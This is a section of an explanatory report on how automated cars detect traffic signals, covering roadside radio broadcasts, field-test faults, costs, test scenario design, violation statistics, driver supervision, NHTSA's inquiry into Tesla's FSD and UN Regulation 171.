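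Waymo updated the software in late 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles to determine whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had installed the update.

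## Getting the answer from outside the car

A remote worker relies on the car's cameras, but a traffic signal can send its state by radio. The controller that switches the lamps already has that state as data. A roadside unit, a small radio usually fixed to a signal pole, can broadcast it to every car with a receiver.

### How the broadcast works

The junction sends two standard messages. The signal phase and timing message (SPaT) gives the current state of each group of signals and when it should change. The MAP message describes the junction's layout. According to a briefing by the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2021), a research group of transport agencies, the core of the MAP message is the latitude and longitude of points along the centreline of each lane that enters or leaves the junction. The message also lists how those lanes connect and which signal group controls each connection.

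The car finds its position, usually by satellite, and works out which lane it is in. It picks the connection that fits its route, takes the signal group number from the MAP message, and looks up that group in the SPaT message. The definition published by ETSI, the European standards body, links the two messages in the same way. The signal group number is tied to a movement and not just a lane, so the method works even in a lane shared by through and left-turning traffic.

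In a sample message from the documentation of Mobilidata, a Flemish traffic-data programme, the signal will probably change 2 seconds after the message's time stamp but might not change for 54 seconds. The range is wide because many signals adjust their green to the traffic. A yellow has a fixed length, so the message can give its end precisely. A car that first learns of a yellow partway through can use the message to work out how much is left, which it couldn't do with a camera.

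The Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) publishes CTI 4501, the American guide to these messages. The Utah Department of Transportation's *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified Connected Intersections* (2025) gives the guide's main requirements. A junction must send about ten SPaT messages a second, and it must send the first one showing yellow within 175 milliseconds of the lamp changing. The Karlsruhe camera system took an average of 184 milliseconds to register a change, so radio saves little time when the camera has a clear view.

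The points in the MAP message must be accurate to 0.2 metres. The Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2025) warns that the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) tool for making these messages can't guarantee this accuracy. The accuracy of the car's own position matters more, because if the car is in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, a sideways error of 1.8 metres puts its estimated position in the next lane, where a different signal may apply. USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024) gives 1.5 metres as the accuracy needed to identify the lane.

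### What a broadcast solves

A truck weakens a radio signal but seldom blocks it, because some of the waves bend over the roof or reflect off the surroundings. In the earlier example at 45 mph, the truck hides the traffic light until it is too late for a normal stop. If the broadcast reaches the car 300 metres from the stop line, the car receives the light's colour about 15 seconds before it gets to the line.

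Broadcasting is of almost no use at stop signs, which have no controller and usually no power supply. A map entry does the same job and costs much less. At traffic lights, a broadcast green doesn't reveal a pedestrian behind the truck or a driver running the red on the other road.

The car also can't tell from radio silence alone whether a junction has no signal, has a signal but no radio, or has a radio that has failed. It needs a stored list of radio-equipped junctions to tell these cases apart. A power cut like the one in San Francisco could shut off the radio along with the lamps, unless the cabinet has a battery.

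### Field tests in Utah and Texas

Utah and a consortium of carmakers tested the state's broadcasts on State Route 224 near Park City. A logger in the signal cabinet recorded when the lamps changed and which messages arrived by radio, and timestamped both with the same clock. The test revealed several serious faults.

| Fault | Consequence for a car at 45 mph |
|---|---|
| No messages on air for up to 18.4 seconds | The car travels 370 metres without an update |
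| A delay of about 6 seconds inside a roadside unit | The car may receive "green" 1.7 seconds after the light has turned red |
| A broadcast yellow that the signal never showed | The car brakes needlessly |
| Wrong end times for all 114 through-traffic yellows from one unit | The car misjudges whether it can get through |

The consequences assume a 4.3-second yellow. The long gap in transmission came from the roadside unit, which received every message from the equipment in the cabinet but failed to transmit them. The false yellow appeared when a vehicle with special priority, such as a fire engine, interrupted the normal signal cycle. The analysis software paired this false yellow with a real one, which produced an apparent delay of nearly nine minutes in the test results.

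These are worst cases and don't show how the junctions usually performed. The Utah Department of Transportation says the junctions were very close to passing and that the remaining faults were in equipment only the manufacturers could fix. But when the project ended in August 2025, no American junction had been shown to meet the full requirements.

A car can check each message's time stamp and discard any message more than a fraction of a second old. This works only if the junction's clock is right, and the Utah team also had trouble with the controllers' clocks.

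During a July 2026 demonstration in Texas, a storm was so heavy that drivers could barely see the signals. The cars still received the signal state and red-light warnings, according to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026). This supports the idea that radio can make up for a camera's poor view in bad weather, but USDOT gives no figures for delay or lost messages.

Neither test covers a layout that has changed. If a crew repaints a through lane as a turn lane and nobody updates the MAP message, every car that relies on the message will follow the wrong signal. One correction at the junction fixes the error for all of them, whereas each company has to correct its own prior map.

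### Forged messages and certificates

Anyone with a suitable radio could try to broadcast a false message that the light is green. To guard against this, roadside units sign their messages using digital certificates, and receivers reject any message without a valid signature. A valid signature shows that an authorised unit sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. The colour can still be wrong, because a genuine unit connected to a faulty controller will sign incorrect messages too.

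The Utah project drafted a policy to close that gap by having the certificate also show that the junction had passed its accuracy tests, but nobody had put it into practice by the time of the report. The Utah Department of Transportation doubts that road agencies can soon meet the security rules proposed for the next version of CTI 4501.

An attacker could record a genuine green message and replay it when the light is red. The signature would still be valid, so the car again depends on the time stamp to detect the replay. False satellite positions, like those in the Apollo experiment, could also make the car match itself to the wrong lane, even when the MAP message is correct.

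Certificates also cause ordinary failures when they expire. A car that rejects an expired certificate can't use the junction's messages, even if the junction is otherwise working. USDOT reports persistent trouble with this and suggests loading three years of certificates in advance or checking them weekly. Weekly checks look safer, because anyone who stole a unit loaded with three years of certificates could sign false messages until the authorities revoked them.

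Road agencies can also check broadcasts for errors by comparing them with traffic. A monitoring system used in the Utah project checks whether vehicles move when the broadcast shows they should, much as Monninger and colleagues checked their map. But the system relies on the few vehicles that transmit their own positions.

### When the broadcast and the camera disagree

If the camera clearly reads a red light but the broadcast is green, the car should brake, because only the light itself has legal force. The car should also brake if the camera reads green and the broadcast is red, because the camera may have read the next lane's signal. Following the more cautious reading will cause some needless braking, for example when a junction broadcasts a false yellow.

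A broadcast green is hardest to handle when a truck hides the lamp, because the camera can't check the message. If the message is right, the car can safely drive on, since even a yellow that starts when the car is 77 metres from the line lasts long enough for it to get through. If the message is 6 seconds late, the car may enter on red. Slowing down until the signal comes into view adds less than a second in the earlier example, so until junctions broadcast more reliably, the car should use the broadcast only as a reason to stop.

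A driverless taxi company could build that record itself by comparing the broadcast with its cars' camera images whenever they have a clear view. To show with 95 percent confidence that a junction sends a false green less than once in 10,000 passes, it would need about 30,000 passes without a false green. At 100 passes a day, that takes 300 days. The result still might not hold during rare events such as a passing fire engine, which is when some of Utah's errors occurred.

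The car also shouldn't use the broadcast to follow a truck more closely. In the Chinese simulator study, drivers followed more closely when a display showed them the hidden signal's colour. If the messages then stopped for 18 seconds, a car that had closed up behind a truck wouldn't see the light in time to stop.

### How many junctions and cars have the equipment

A tentative count in USDOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Update* (2025) lists 4,366 roadside units in operation and 6,449 planned. The country has about 300,000 junctions with signals, so the working units would cover only about 1.5 percent of them even if each stood at a different junction. The units are concentrated in a few places. Utah had 1,028 and the Texas programme more than 1,000, according to slides from the MD CAV Working Group's *2025 CV Workshop* (2025).

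Cars are further behind. The same USDOT count lists 1,465 vehicle units in operation, and the 215 planned for the Utah programme are all for buses, snowploughs, emergency vehicles and other fleets. The Utah Department of Transportation says that production cars do not yet have red-light warnings based on these messages. But the 2026 demonstrations in Texas and Utah included carmakers' vehicles with built-in equipment.

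The government's 2024 plan set a much higher target of equipping a quarter of the signals in the 75 largest metropolitan areas with the technology by 2028, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*. Some existing units use an older radio standard, which the Federal Communications Commission is due to remove from all licences on 14 December 2026. USDOT put a national map of deployments online in 2026, but its *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool* (2026) calls the map a prototype whose data still need checking.

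Signal data can also reach cars over the mobile phone network, without a radio at the junction. By 2021 Audi offered such a service at more than 22,000 American junctions, according to conceptcarz's *Audi brings Traffic Light Information to Los Angeles, New York* (2021). That is about five times the number of roadside units in the later count. The service advises drivers what speed will get them a green light. A late or missing update matters much less for this than for stopping at a red light.

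Europe uses its own version of the same two messages, and China is equipping roads in selected pilot cities. A carmaker that sells in all three markets has to support different radio and message standards, which makes the equipment harder to justify while so few junctions use it.

### What it costs and who pays

The costs below come from USDOT, the Utah Department of Transportation and two entries in USDOT's cost database: *Connected Vehicle System Deployment Costs are Estimated at $3,000 to $5,000* (2025) and *Total System Cost* (2023). The 2023 entry covers a pedestrian-warning system in Maryland.

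| Item | Cost | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside unit | $900–5,250, plus $1,000–8,000 to set up and test | Road agency |
| Signal controller upgrade | $2,200–13,000 | Road agency |
| Lidar survey to check the MAP message | $3,000 | Road agency |
| Upkeep of one junction | $2,000–3,000 a year | Road agency |
| Junction that also detects pedestrians | $84,000, with a year's maintenance | Road agency |
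| Unit in the vehicle | $2,000–3,000 | Fleet owner or car buyer |

Nationwide deployment would cost $6.5 billion, or about $22,000 for each of 300,000 junctions, based on an industry estimate in 5GAA's *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone with the First "Day One Deployment District"* (2025). Upkeep at Washington State's rate would add $600 million to $900 million a year, so total upkeep would match the installation cost within about ten years.

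Federal grants and formula funds can cover part of the cost, as ITS Digest's *USDOT Releases Fact Sheet on Federal Funding Sources for V2X Deployments* (2024) describes. The larger obstacle is that carmakers and agencies are waiting for each other. Carmakers told the Utah project that too few junctions had passed validation, and according to the project's report, agencies may see little reason to pay while no production cars use the messages.

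### Sharing what others detect

Radio can also pass on what other vehicles' sensors detect. *LiveMap* (Liu, Han and Xie, 2020) gives the example of a truck that sends the car behind it information about an oncoming vehicle. In this system, cars detect objects with their own cameras, and a server linked to the mobile network merges the detections and sends updates to every connected car in under a second. In tests, the system cut the average delay by 34.1 percent compared with a baseline, but that result doesn't show how many hidden vehicles the system would reveal.

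The truck ahead usually has a view of the signal, so it could in principle send the colour to the car behind. LiveMap recognises traffic lights, but the database in the paper has no field for their colour. The car would also have to determine whether the colour applied to traffic going straight or turning.

Sensors mounted on a pole at the junction can view traffic from above, so a truck blocks less of their view. The Texas Department of Transportation (2026) partnered with an automated shuttle operator to test roadside sensors and radios in College Station, with the aim of protecting pedestrians and cyclists. Damerow and colleagues point out that such systems need every participant's clock and position to agree, and that most junctions and vehicles lack the equipment.

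A junction could also warn other drivers about a car that is about to run the red. FHWA's *The Effects of In-Vehicle and Infrastructure-Based Collision Warnings at Signalized Intersections* (2009) cites an estimate that warnings could prevent up to 88 percent of the resulting crashes. The estimate assumes that 80 percent of violators respond and that 40 percent of potential victims get a warning and react to it, so the share prevented is 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. FHWA calls these assumptions arbitrary. If the violator is an automated car that has missed the light and has no receiver for the warning, it won't respond, and the same calculation gives 40 percent.

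### Changing the road

An extra signal at the roadside helps every car and driver, with or without a radio. In the Florida simulator, fewer people following a bus ran the red when there was an extra signal. At a 2-second gap and 45 mph, a signal 4 metres to the right comes into view from 124 metres away. The car then has 21 metres to spare before it must brake if the signal is 25 metres past the stop line, and 46 metres if it is at the line, on the near side of the junction.

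A near-side signal is hard to see once the car has stopped. When the camera is 3 metres short of the signal, the signal is 53 degrees off to the side, and a 50-degree lens covers only 25 degrees on each side. The junction therefore still needs a far-side signal to show the stopped car when to go.

The beacon on an advance warning sign has to start flashing before the light turns yellow. If the sign stands 150 metres before the line on a 45 mph road, a car takes 7.5 seconds to reach the line, so with a 4.3-second yellow, the beacon has to start 3.2 seconds before the yellow. A flashing beacon gives a car behind a truck good reason to brake, but the car shouldn't treat a dark beacon as permission to go, because the lamp may have failed.

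At stop signs, the simplest change is to move parked vehicles further back. In the earlier example at 25 mph, the truck had to be 16 metres from the sign, while the usual legal minimum is 9. Extending the no-parking zone by 7 metres removes about one parking space. On a 35 mph road, the truck has to be about 29 metres back, which removes three spaces. If a town wants to keep the parking, it can put a second stop sign on the left side of the road, where a truck parked on the right can't block the view of it.

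The road's owner pays for all of these changes. Painting markings, putting up a sign or trimming a tree costs far less than equipping a junction with radio, but a new signal needs a pole, a foundation and wiring. For a stop sign hidden behind parked trucks, a longer no-parking zone is better value because it works for the drivers and cars already on the road.

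## Testing the system and investigating a failure

Maps, cameras and broadcasts each fail in particular situations, and a car may drive for months without encountering one of them. A tester therefore has to stage those situations. After a violation on the road, an investigator needs much the same information as the tester, but has to recover it from whatever the car recorded.

### A grid of scenarios

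A tester can pick a few values for each condition that affects whether the car can stop, then combine them.

| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Speed | 25, 35, 45 and 55 mph |
| Vehicle ahead | Car (1.5 m tall), van (2.8 m) or tractor-trailer (4.1 m) |
| Starting gap | 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds |
| Signal position | Overhead at 12, 25 or 55 m past the stop line, or on a pole 4 m to the right |
| Map | Correct, stale or missing |
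| Light | Stays green; turns yellow when only the vehicle ahead can get through; or is already red, and the vehicle ahead runs it |

These settings make 1,728 combinations. The ordinary car in the second row is a control because it hides almost nothing. The runs with a green light are also controls. Without them, an automated vehicle that stopped at every junction would pass the test.

The most revealing stale map to test is one that links the car's lane to the adjacent lane's signal, because a car that relies on that link may run a red light in plain view. A map that places a signal two metres from its true position would test how well the software handles a misplaced region of interest.

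The tester should control the truck but let the car adjust its following distance. A car that starts 2 seconds behind a tractor-trailer at 45 mph can pass the overhead-signal runs only by dropping back or slowing early. Without a map, it would have to do this behind every tall vehicle, so the runs without a map test its driving habits more than its perception.

A smaller grid covers stop signs. It combines four positions for a parked truck (5, 10, 16 or 30 metres short of the sign), two speeds, two kinds of junction (two-way and all-way stops) and three states of the map, which gives 48 scenarios. A third grid covers cars that have already stopped at a red light. The car waits for 10, 30 or 90 seconds, then one of four things happens: the next lane gets a green arrow, a neighbouring car starts moving while its own light is red, the side road's signal turns green, or a truck crosses and briefly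 hides the light. Repeating these tests with three states of the map adds 36 scenarios, bringing the total to 1,812.

The pass criteria have to cover more than whether the car crossed the line.

| What the tester checks | Pass |
|---|---|
| Stopping | The car stops behind the line and within 2 m of it |
| Braking | No harder than 3 m/s² with a correct map, and never 5 m/s² or more |
| Waiting | The car stays put until its own signal turns green |
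| Green light | The car sets off within 3 seconds, and loses no more than 2 seconds to a green light it could not see at first |
| Information for the driver | The display shows the right signal state, and any warning leaves time to brake |

The 2-metre and 3-second limits come from the Beijing draft for closed tracks. The upper limit on braking matches UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule for Level 2 systems, which defines a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent it. The 2-second limit for a hidden green light is a judgement. Slowing down for one added only 0.7 seconds in the earlier example, so the limit allows for some extra caution.

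### Simulation, track and road

Simulation suits the full grid because failures there harm no one. If the tester runs each scenario 100 times, varying the weather, the lighting and small errors in the car's position, the grid takes 181,200 runs. At 30 seconds each, that is about 1,500 hours of simulated driving, or 15 hours on 100 computers.

The simulation results depend on how accurately the simulated camera matches the real one. A tester can check this by repeating some scenarios on a track and comparing when the software first reads the signal on the track and in simulation. The most informative scenarios are close to the limits calculated from the geometry. In the earlier example at 45 mph, the car needs a gap of 3.4 seconds, so the track runs should include gaps of 3 and 4 seconds. The track needs a programmable signal and a real truck that drives through the junction, but no cross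 traffic. Sixty scenarios with five runs each make 300 runs, which take 25 hours at five minutes a run.

Nobody can safely stage a missed red light on a public road, so road tests are better for finding situations the grid left out and measuring how often each occurs. A trained driver has to step in before a violation, so the tester should replay each intervention in simulation to find out whether the car would have stopped by itself.

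### How simulator benchmarks score violations

In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions move the simulated car, which changes what its cameras record next. Much of the published research uses CARLA, a free driving simulator, for these tests. Under CARLA's long-standing scoring rule, the score is the percentage of the route the software completes, multiplied by 0.7 for each red light it runs, 0.8 for each stop sign it ignores and 0.5 for each pedestrian it hits.

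This rule can reward the wrong choice. Suppose a car cannot read a signal halfway along a route. It scores 50 if it waits there forever, but 70 if it runs the red light and finishes the route.

High average scores can also hide many violations. LEAD, the system by Nguyen and colleagues, scored 95 out of 100 on Bench2Drive. If running red lights had been its only fault, it could have run one on every sixth route and still earned that score. It finished 87 percent of the routes without any violation or crash, so it ran red lights on at most 13 percent of them, but neither figure separates red-light violations from other faults. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, so even a perfect result would show with 95 percent confidence only that the software fails on fewer than about 1.4 percent of similar routes.

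The separate red-light figures given earlier are worse: 2.03 percent for *DriveZero* in a simulator and 6.8 percent for *RedLight-VLA* on recordings, where a mistake early in the approach could not affect what came next. The two percentages aren't comparable, but both are thousands of times higher than 1 in 100,000, a possible target for a road test.

CARLA's leaderboard reports violations per kilometre but not how many red lights the car met, and it has no separate score for signals hidden by trucks. The standard tests also leave out stale maps, flickering lamps and the supervising driver. A car that brakes violently at the line can score as well as one that slows smoothly. The benchmarks are useful for comparing two versions of a network, but they can't show that either is safe enough for the road.

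### How many crossings a test needs

Suppose a car runs a signal with probability *p* each time it crosses a junction. If the crossings are independent, the chance of *n* crossings without a violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below 1 in 100,000, a clean record that long must have less than a 5 percent chance of happening at that rate:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln (1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000

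A single violation raises the number of crossings needed to about 474,000, and two raise it to 630,000. A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300,000 crossings without a violation. At 1 in a million, the chance is 74 percent. To pass good systems reliably, a tester needs a longer test that allows a few violations.

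Crossings where the light is red matter most. If the light is green at half of all crossings, a car that ignored signals completely would still handle half of them correctly. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 crossings would then mean 1 in 50,000 crossings where the light is red, and only 150,000 of the 300,000 crossings would test whether the software stops the car. Crossings where the light turns yellow during the approach should count as tests too, since the car may have to stop.

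Violations per mile is an even worse measure, because motorways have few signals. A company could halve its rate just by having its customers drive more on motorways.

Tesla's customers have driven 8 billion miles with FSD. If they met one signal every ten miles, they crossed 800 million signals, but a count of the violations, including those that drivers prevented, is missing. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked for monthly totals of miles, vehicle-days and ignition cycles with FSD engaged, but not for the number of signals crossed. Even complete answers would not give a rate of violations per crossing unless Tesla or the agency matched the cars' routes to a map of signals.

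The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which the repeated failures at Joppa make doubtful. Suppose one junction in 1,000 has a layout that makes the software fail every time. A tester who crosses 100 junctions 3,000 times each will complete the required 300,000 crossings, but has a 90 percent chance of never visiting a bad junction. To show that fewer than 1 junction in 1,000 is bad, the tester has to visit about 3,000 different junctions. One crossing of each is enough, because the software would fail every time at a bad one.

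Rare conditions cause a similar problem. If a truck hides the signal on 1 percent of crossings, then 300,000 crossings without a failure include only 3,000 with a hidden signal. Those 3,000 alone show only that the failure rate with a hidden signal is below 1 in 1,000. The scenario grid can supply more runs with hidden signals, provided the simulator is realistic.

Bloomfield and colleagues offer a way to organise these doubts. They write a safety case as a claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two, then look for "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a video of the car running a red light. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, and their examples include insufficient test coverage. The 300,000 crossings have this weakness because they cover only 100 junctions, and more crossings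 at the same junctions would not remove it.

The system needs to be reassessed after every software update. A clean record with the old version is some evidence about the new one if the update changed only the map of one junction, but much weaker evidence if the company retrained the whole network. Rerunning the grid after each update is easy, but only a company with a large fleet can feasibly repeat 300,000 real crossings.

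### The supervising driver

At Level 2, a test should treat the driver as part of the system. Tesla says FSD requires a fully attentive driver at all times. NHTSA also holds the driver responsible, but is investigating whether some of FSD's unexpected actions "forestall the driver's supervision". These positions are compatible, because the law can hold drivers responsible even for errors they had too little time to correct.

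There can be little time to act when a car sets off from rest against a red light. The figures in the table are based on a gentle start at 1.5 m/s² followed by hard braking at 6 m/s².

| Time before the brakes act | Distance by then | Speed by then | Distance when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.8 m | 3 mph | 0.9 m |
| 2 seconds | 3.0 m | 7 mph | 3.8 m |
| 3 seconds | 6.8 m | 10 mph | 8.4 m |
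| 4 seconds | 12.0 m | 13 mph | 15.0 m |

If the car is waiting one metre behind the line, the driver has about a second to stop it before it crosses the line. If the nearest lane of cross traffic starts 6 metres beyond the car's front bumper, the driver has 2.5 seconds to keep the car out of that lane, though by then it will be in the crosswalk.

Attentive drivers often need most of that time. In Harb's simulator, drivers who followed a car and stopped for the yellow took an average of 2.02 seconds to start braking. They were driving manually with a clear view of the signal. In experiments on taking back control from automation, most of them in simulators, drivers typically take an average of 2 to 3 seconds after a warning, and some take far longer. A driver watching the light with a foot over the brake can react faster than these averages, but a driver who has just watched the car stop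 correctly and then looked away probably can't.

The driver may also get no warning in the restart case. If the software has misread the red light as green, or is following the next lane's signal, it detects no problem that would trigger an alert. Some owners told NHTSA that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do as it approached a red light. A useful warning has to come from something that doesn't share the error, such as a separate program that checks the plan against the map and the signals, or a broadcast from the junction.

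The display can help if it shows which signal the car is responding to as well as the signal's colour. A driver who sees the next lane's arrow highlighted could then catch the mistake before the car moves. But the driver would have to look at the screen instead of the road at every junction.

Another solution is to require the driver's approval before the car sets off. UN Regulation 171 already has a category of driver-confirmed manoeuvres, in which the car proposes an action and waits for the driver to approve it. If this rule applied to restarts at traffic lights, drivers would have as much time as they needed. However, they would have to press a button at every red light, and after a few hundred correct proposals some would probably press it without looking.

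### Attention and better software

A driver who catches most errors makes the system much safer, but drivers may catch fewer of them as the software improves. Suppose the software would run 1 red light in 10,000 and the driver prevents 90 percent of these violations. The car then runs 1 in 100,000. If a new version of the software is ten times better, but the driver has relaxed and prevents only half of the violations, the car runs 1 in 200,000, which is only a twofold improvement.

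UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to its regulation that better systems lead drivers to supervise less. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, makes the same argument in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, calls it "a recipe for disaster" to have people watch a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second.

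Cameras that watch the driver's eyes address only part of the problem. Under the original version of the UN regulation, the car must warn a driver to look at the road after at most 5 seconds of looking away, strengthen the warning within another 3 seconds, and tell the driver to take control within 5 seconds after that. At 45 mph, the car covers 100 metres before the first warning and about 260 before the last if it uses all the time allowed. If the driver looks away 77 metres from the line, where the car should start braking, and the car doesn't brake, it reaches the line in 3.8 seconds, before the first warning is due.

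The deadline for the first warning applies only above 10 km/h, so it doesn't cover a driver looking at a phone while the car waits at a red light. A car that accelerates from rest at 1.5 m/s² takes 1.9 seconds to reach that speed and travels 2.6 metres in that time.

The regulation also lets a system treat the driver as attentive again after a look at the road as short as 200 milliseconds, depending on the situation. That may be enough to notice a car braking ahead, but it is hardly enough to find the right signal at a wide junction. UNECE accepts that monitoring can detect where drivers are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road.

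A tester can measure the driver and the software together. Ordinary owners, not trained test drivers, would ride through several dozen junctions in a simulator with the software working perfectly, until it pulled away at a red light. If all 29 of 29 people stopped the car in time, the tester could be 95 percent confident that more than 90 percent of such drivers can. Each person can take part only once, because a second failure would not surprise them. The result would also depend on how long people had used the system, since an hour in a simulator can't build the same trust as a year of commuting.

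### What NHTSA asked Tesla

NHTSA's letter of 3 December 2025 is a good model for investigating a violation. For each incident, the agency asked for the location, the versions of the car's software, FSD and the map data for that location, and any alert the driver received. It also asked for the time between the first alert and the violation, and the car's speed when the alert came.

For each incident with a crash, Tesla also had to supply the timeline described earlier, which runs from 30 seconds before the first violation until the last violation, the crash or the driver's takeover, whichever came latest. Besides what the software perceived and whether that conflicted with the map, the timeline covers:

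- the movement the software planned, and what it showed or told the driver about that plan
- each stop and each start from rest
- faults in the system, and all warnings
- where the software judged the driver's attention and hands to be
- the driver's own steering, braking and use of the accelerator.

Tesla then had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened, and a useful answer includes how many seconds of warning the driver had. If the plan changed from "wait" to "go" 0.4 seconds before the car moved, and the display changed at the same moment, the driver had 0.4 seconds more than the table of restarts allows. If the display showed a green light for 10 seconds while the real one was red, an attentive driver had plenty of time to notice the error but may not have expected the car to act on it.

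A 30-second timeline is long enough if the car never stopped. At 45 mph, a car covers 600 metres in that time, including the stretch where it could have dropped back from a truck. But if the car waited at a red light for a minute before setting off, the timeline would leave out its approach, when it first detected the signals and decided which one to obey. An investigator should then start the timeline 30 seconds before the car stopped.

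### Separating the causes

The answers distinguish errors that look identical from the pavement.

| Error | What the timeline shows | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The camera's reading conflicts with the map, and the plan follows the map | Other cars with the same map version fail there, and a corrected map cures it |
| Range | The first correct reading comes too late, with nothing in the way | The car also reads that signal late on an empty road |
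| Occlusion | The first correct reading comes when a truck moves out of the line of sight | In a replay without the truck, the reading comes earlier |
| Colour | The signal is in view, but the logged state differs from the video | The same images produce the same misreading |
| Assignment | Every colour is right, but the plan changes with another lane's signal | In a replay, changing only that signal changes the plan |
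| Decision | The software has the right signal and reads it as red, but still plans to go | The plan stays the same when the other signals change |

In the earlier example, a car in a left-turn lane sets off against its red arrow when the through signal turns green. If the log shows the arrow as green, the software misread it. If the log shows the arrow as red, the software either followed the through signal or copied the car in the next lane. Investigators can find out which by running two replays, changing only the through signal in one and only the neighbouring car in the other.

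NHTSA's list doesn't include which signal the software assigned to the car's lane, so an investigator has to infer this from the planned movement. The list also omits the position and height of the vehicle ahead, which are needed to establish that a truck hid the signal. The agency did ask for video and any other material details, and both might supply the missing information. The video comes from the car's own cameras, so it should show whether they had a clear view.

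If a single network turns images directly into a path, even an accurate log of what it detected may not explain the car's behaviour. Replaying the recorded data through the software is more reliable, but it requires the exact software version and, in practice, the carmaker's cooperation.

A severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the company receives no automatic report, according to Senator Markey's office. Investigators then have to recover the car's computer, as the victims' lawyers did after the crash at Key Largo.

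Retrieving the data takes time even when they exist. In February 2026 Tesla told NHTSA that it first had to convert the video, crash-recorder data and vehicle logs into readable files. In March NHTSA gave it until 13 April to describe its own tests and the changes it had made to the system. According to NHTSA's extension memo, the agency and Tesla had agreed to limit those answers to FSD (Supervised). That may leave out the earlier FSD (Beta), which Tesla recalled in 2023 partly because it drove straight from turn-only lanes. If so, investigators would find it harder to learn whether that fault was ever fixed.

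A company that refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, and the public then gets a redacted copy. So the agency could establish the cause of a traffic violation without other carmakers or the cars' owners learning the details.

### What the rules require

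UN Regulation 171 took effect on 22 September 2024. It covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems, and a carmaker needs official approval under it before sale. The original version requires a system to "be designed to respond to traffic lights, stop signs" and similar controls that apply to its lane.

Read literally, this clause does not cover a car that drives straight through a red light. It belongs to a set of rules for manoeuvres, such as turning at a junction or driving round a roundabout, and the regulation defines a manoeuvre as a movement that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. However, a more general clause requires the system to respond to its surroundings as its intended function requires, so a carmaker whose system is meant to stop at lights would still have to show that it does.

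UNECE uses "shall" for requirements that a system must always meet. It uses "shall be designed to" where authorities can check the design more easily than the performance, and "shall aim to" where success may not always be possible. The requirements for traffic lights and stop signs use "shall be designed to", and those for right-of-way rules use "shall aim to". An approval therefore doesn't certify any particular rate of stopping at red lights.

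Two other clauses are relevant to hidden signals. The carmaker must document any limit that the system can't detect for itself and justify why the system is still safe. A camera that can't detect when a truck is hiding a signal would seem to have such a limit. The rules on following distance are less demanding. A passenger car can comply by notifying the driver, when the system is first switched on during a drive, if the gap is set below 2 seconds. But a car following a tractor-trailer at a 2-second gap is too close to see most overhead signals in time.

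Before approval, the authority audits the carmaker's safety documents, and the car is tested on a track and on public roads. Simulation may add to the evidence if the carmaker shows that it is credible. After approval, the carmaker must report any collision that leads to medical treatment or sets off an airbag if the system was on within the previous 5 seconds. It also sends a yearly report with the distance driven and the number of times the system shut down. Neither report has to include the number of red lights that the car ran without a crash, which is needed for the statistics.

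In June 2026 the countries that apply the regulation adopted further amendments, the 02 series, and a separate regulation for fully automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records a late edit to the draft, concerning cars that set off from rest, that added the words "for more than 2 seconds immediately prior to the drive off". The phrase looks like a condition on the driver's attention before the car moves. If so, it would partly close the gap in the original rules for cars waiting at red lights.

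Some governments doubted whether the amendments were supported by enough evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* includes the record of a January 2026 meeting at which China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. Norway's representative worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system would bring driver assistance too close to full automation. That objection is serious for junctions, because the software has to do more in the new uses while the driver remains the only backup.

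At the same meeting, China's representative said the country was developing its own national standard for these systems and watching the UN regulation closely. The Beijing draft described earlier shows what a concrete requirement could look like, but it is a local test for automated cars.

The United States does not apply the UN regulation. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard specifies how a Level 2 system must respond to a red light or stop sign. State traffic law applies to the driver. NHTSA can require crash reports, investigate, and seek a recall if it finds a defect that makes the car unsafe, but only after the software is on the road. A carmaker can therefore release a system designed to stop at traffic lights without first showing any authority how often it fails to stop.
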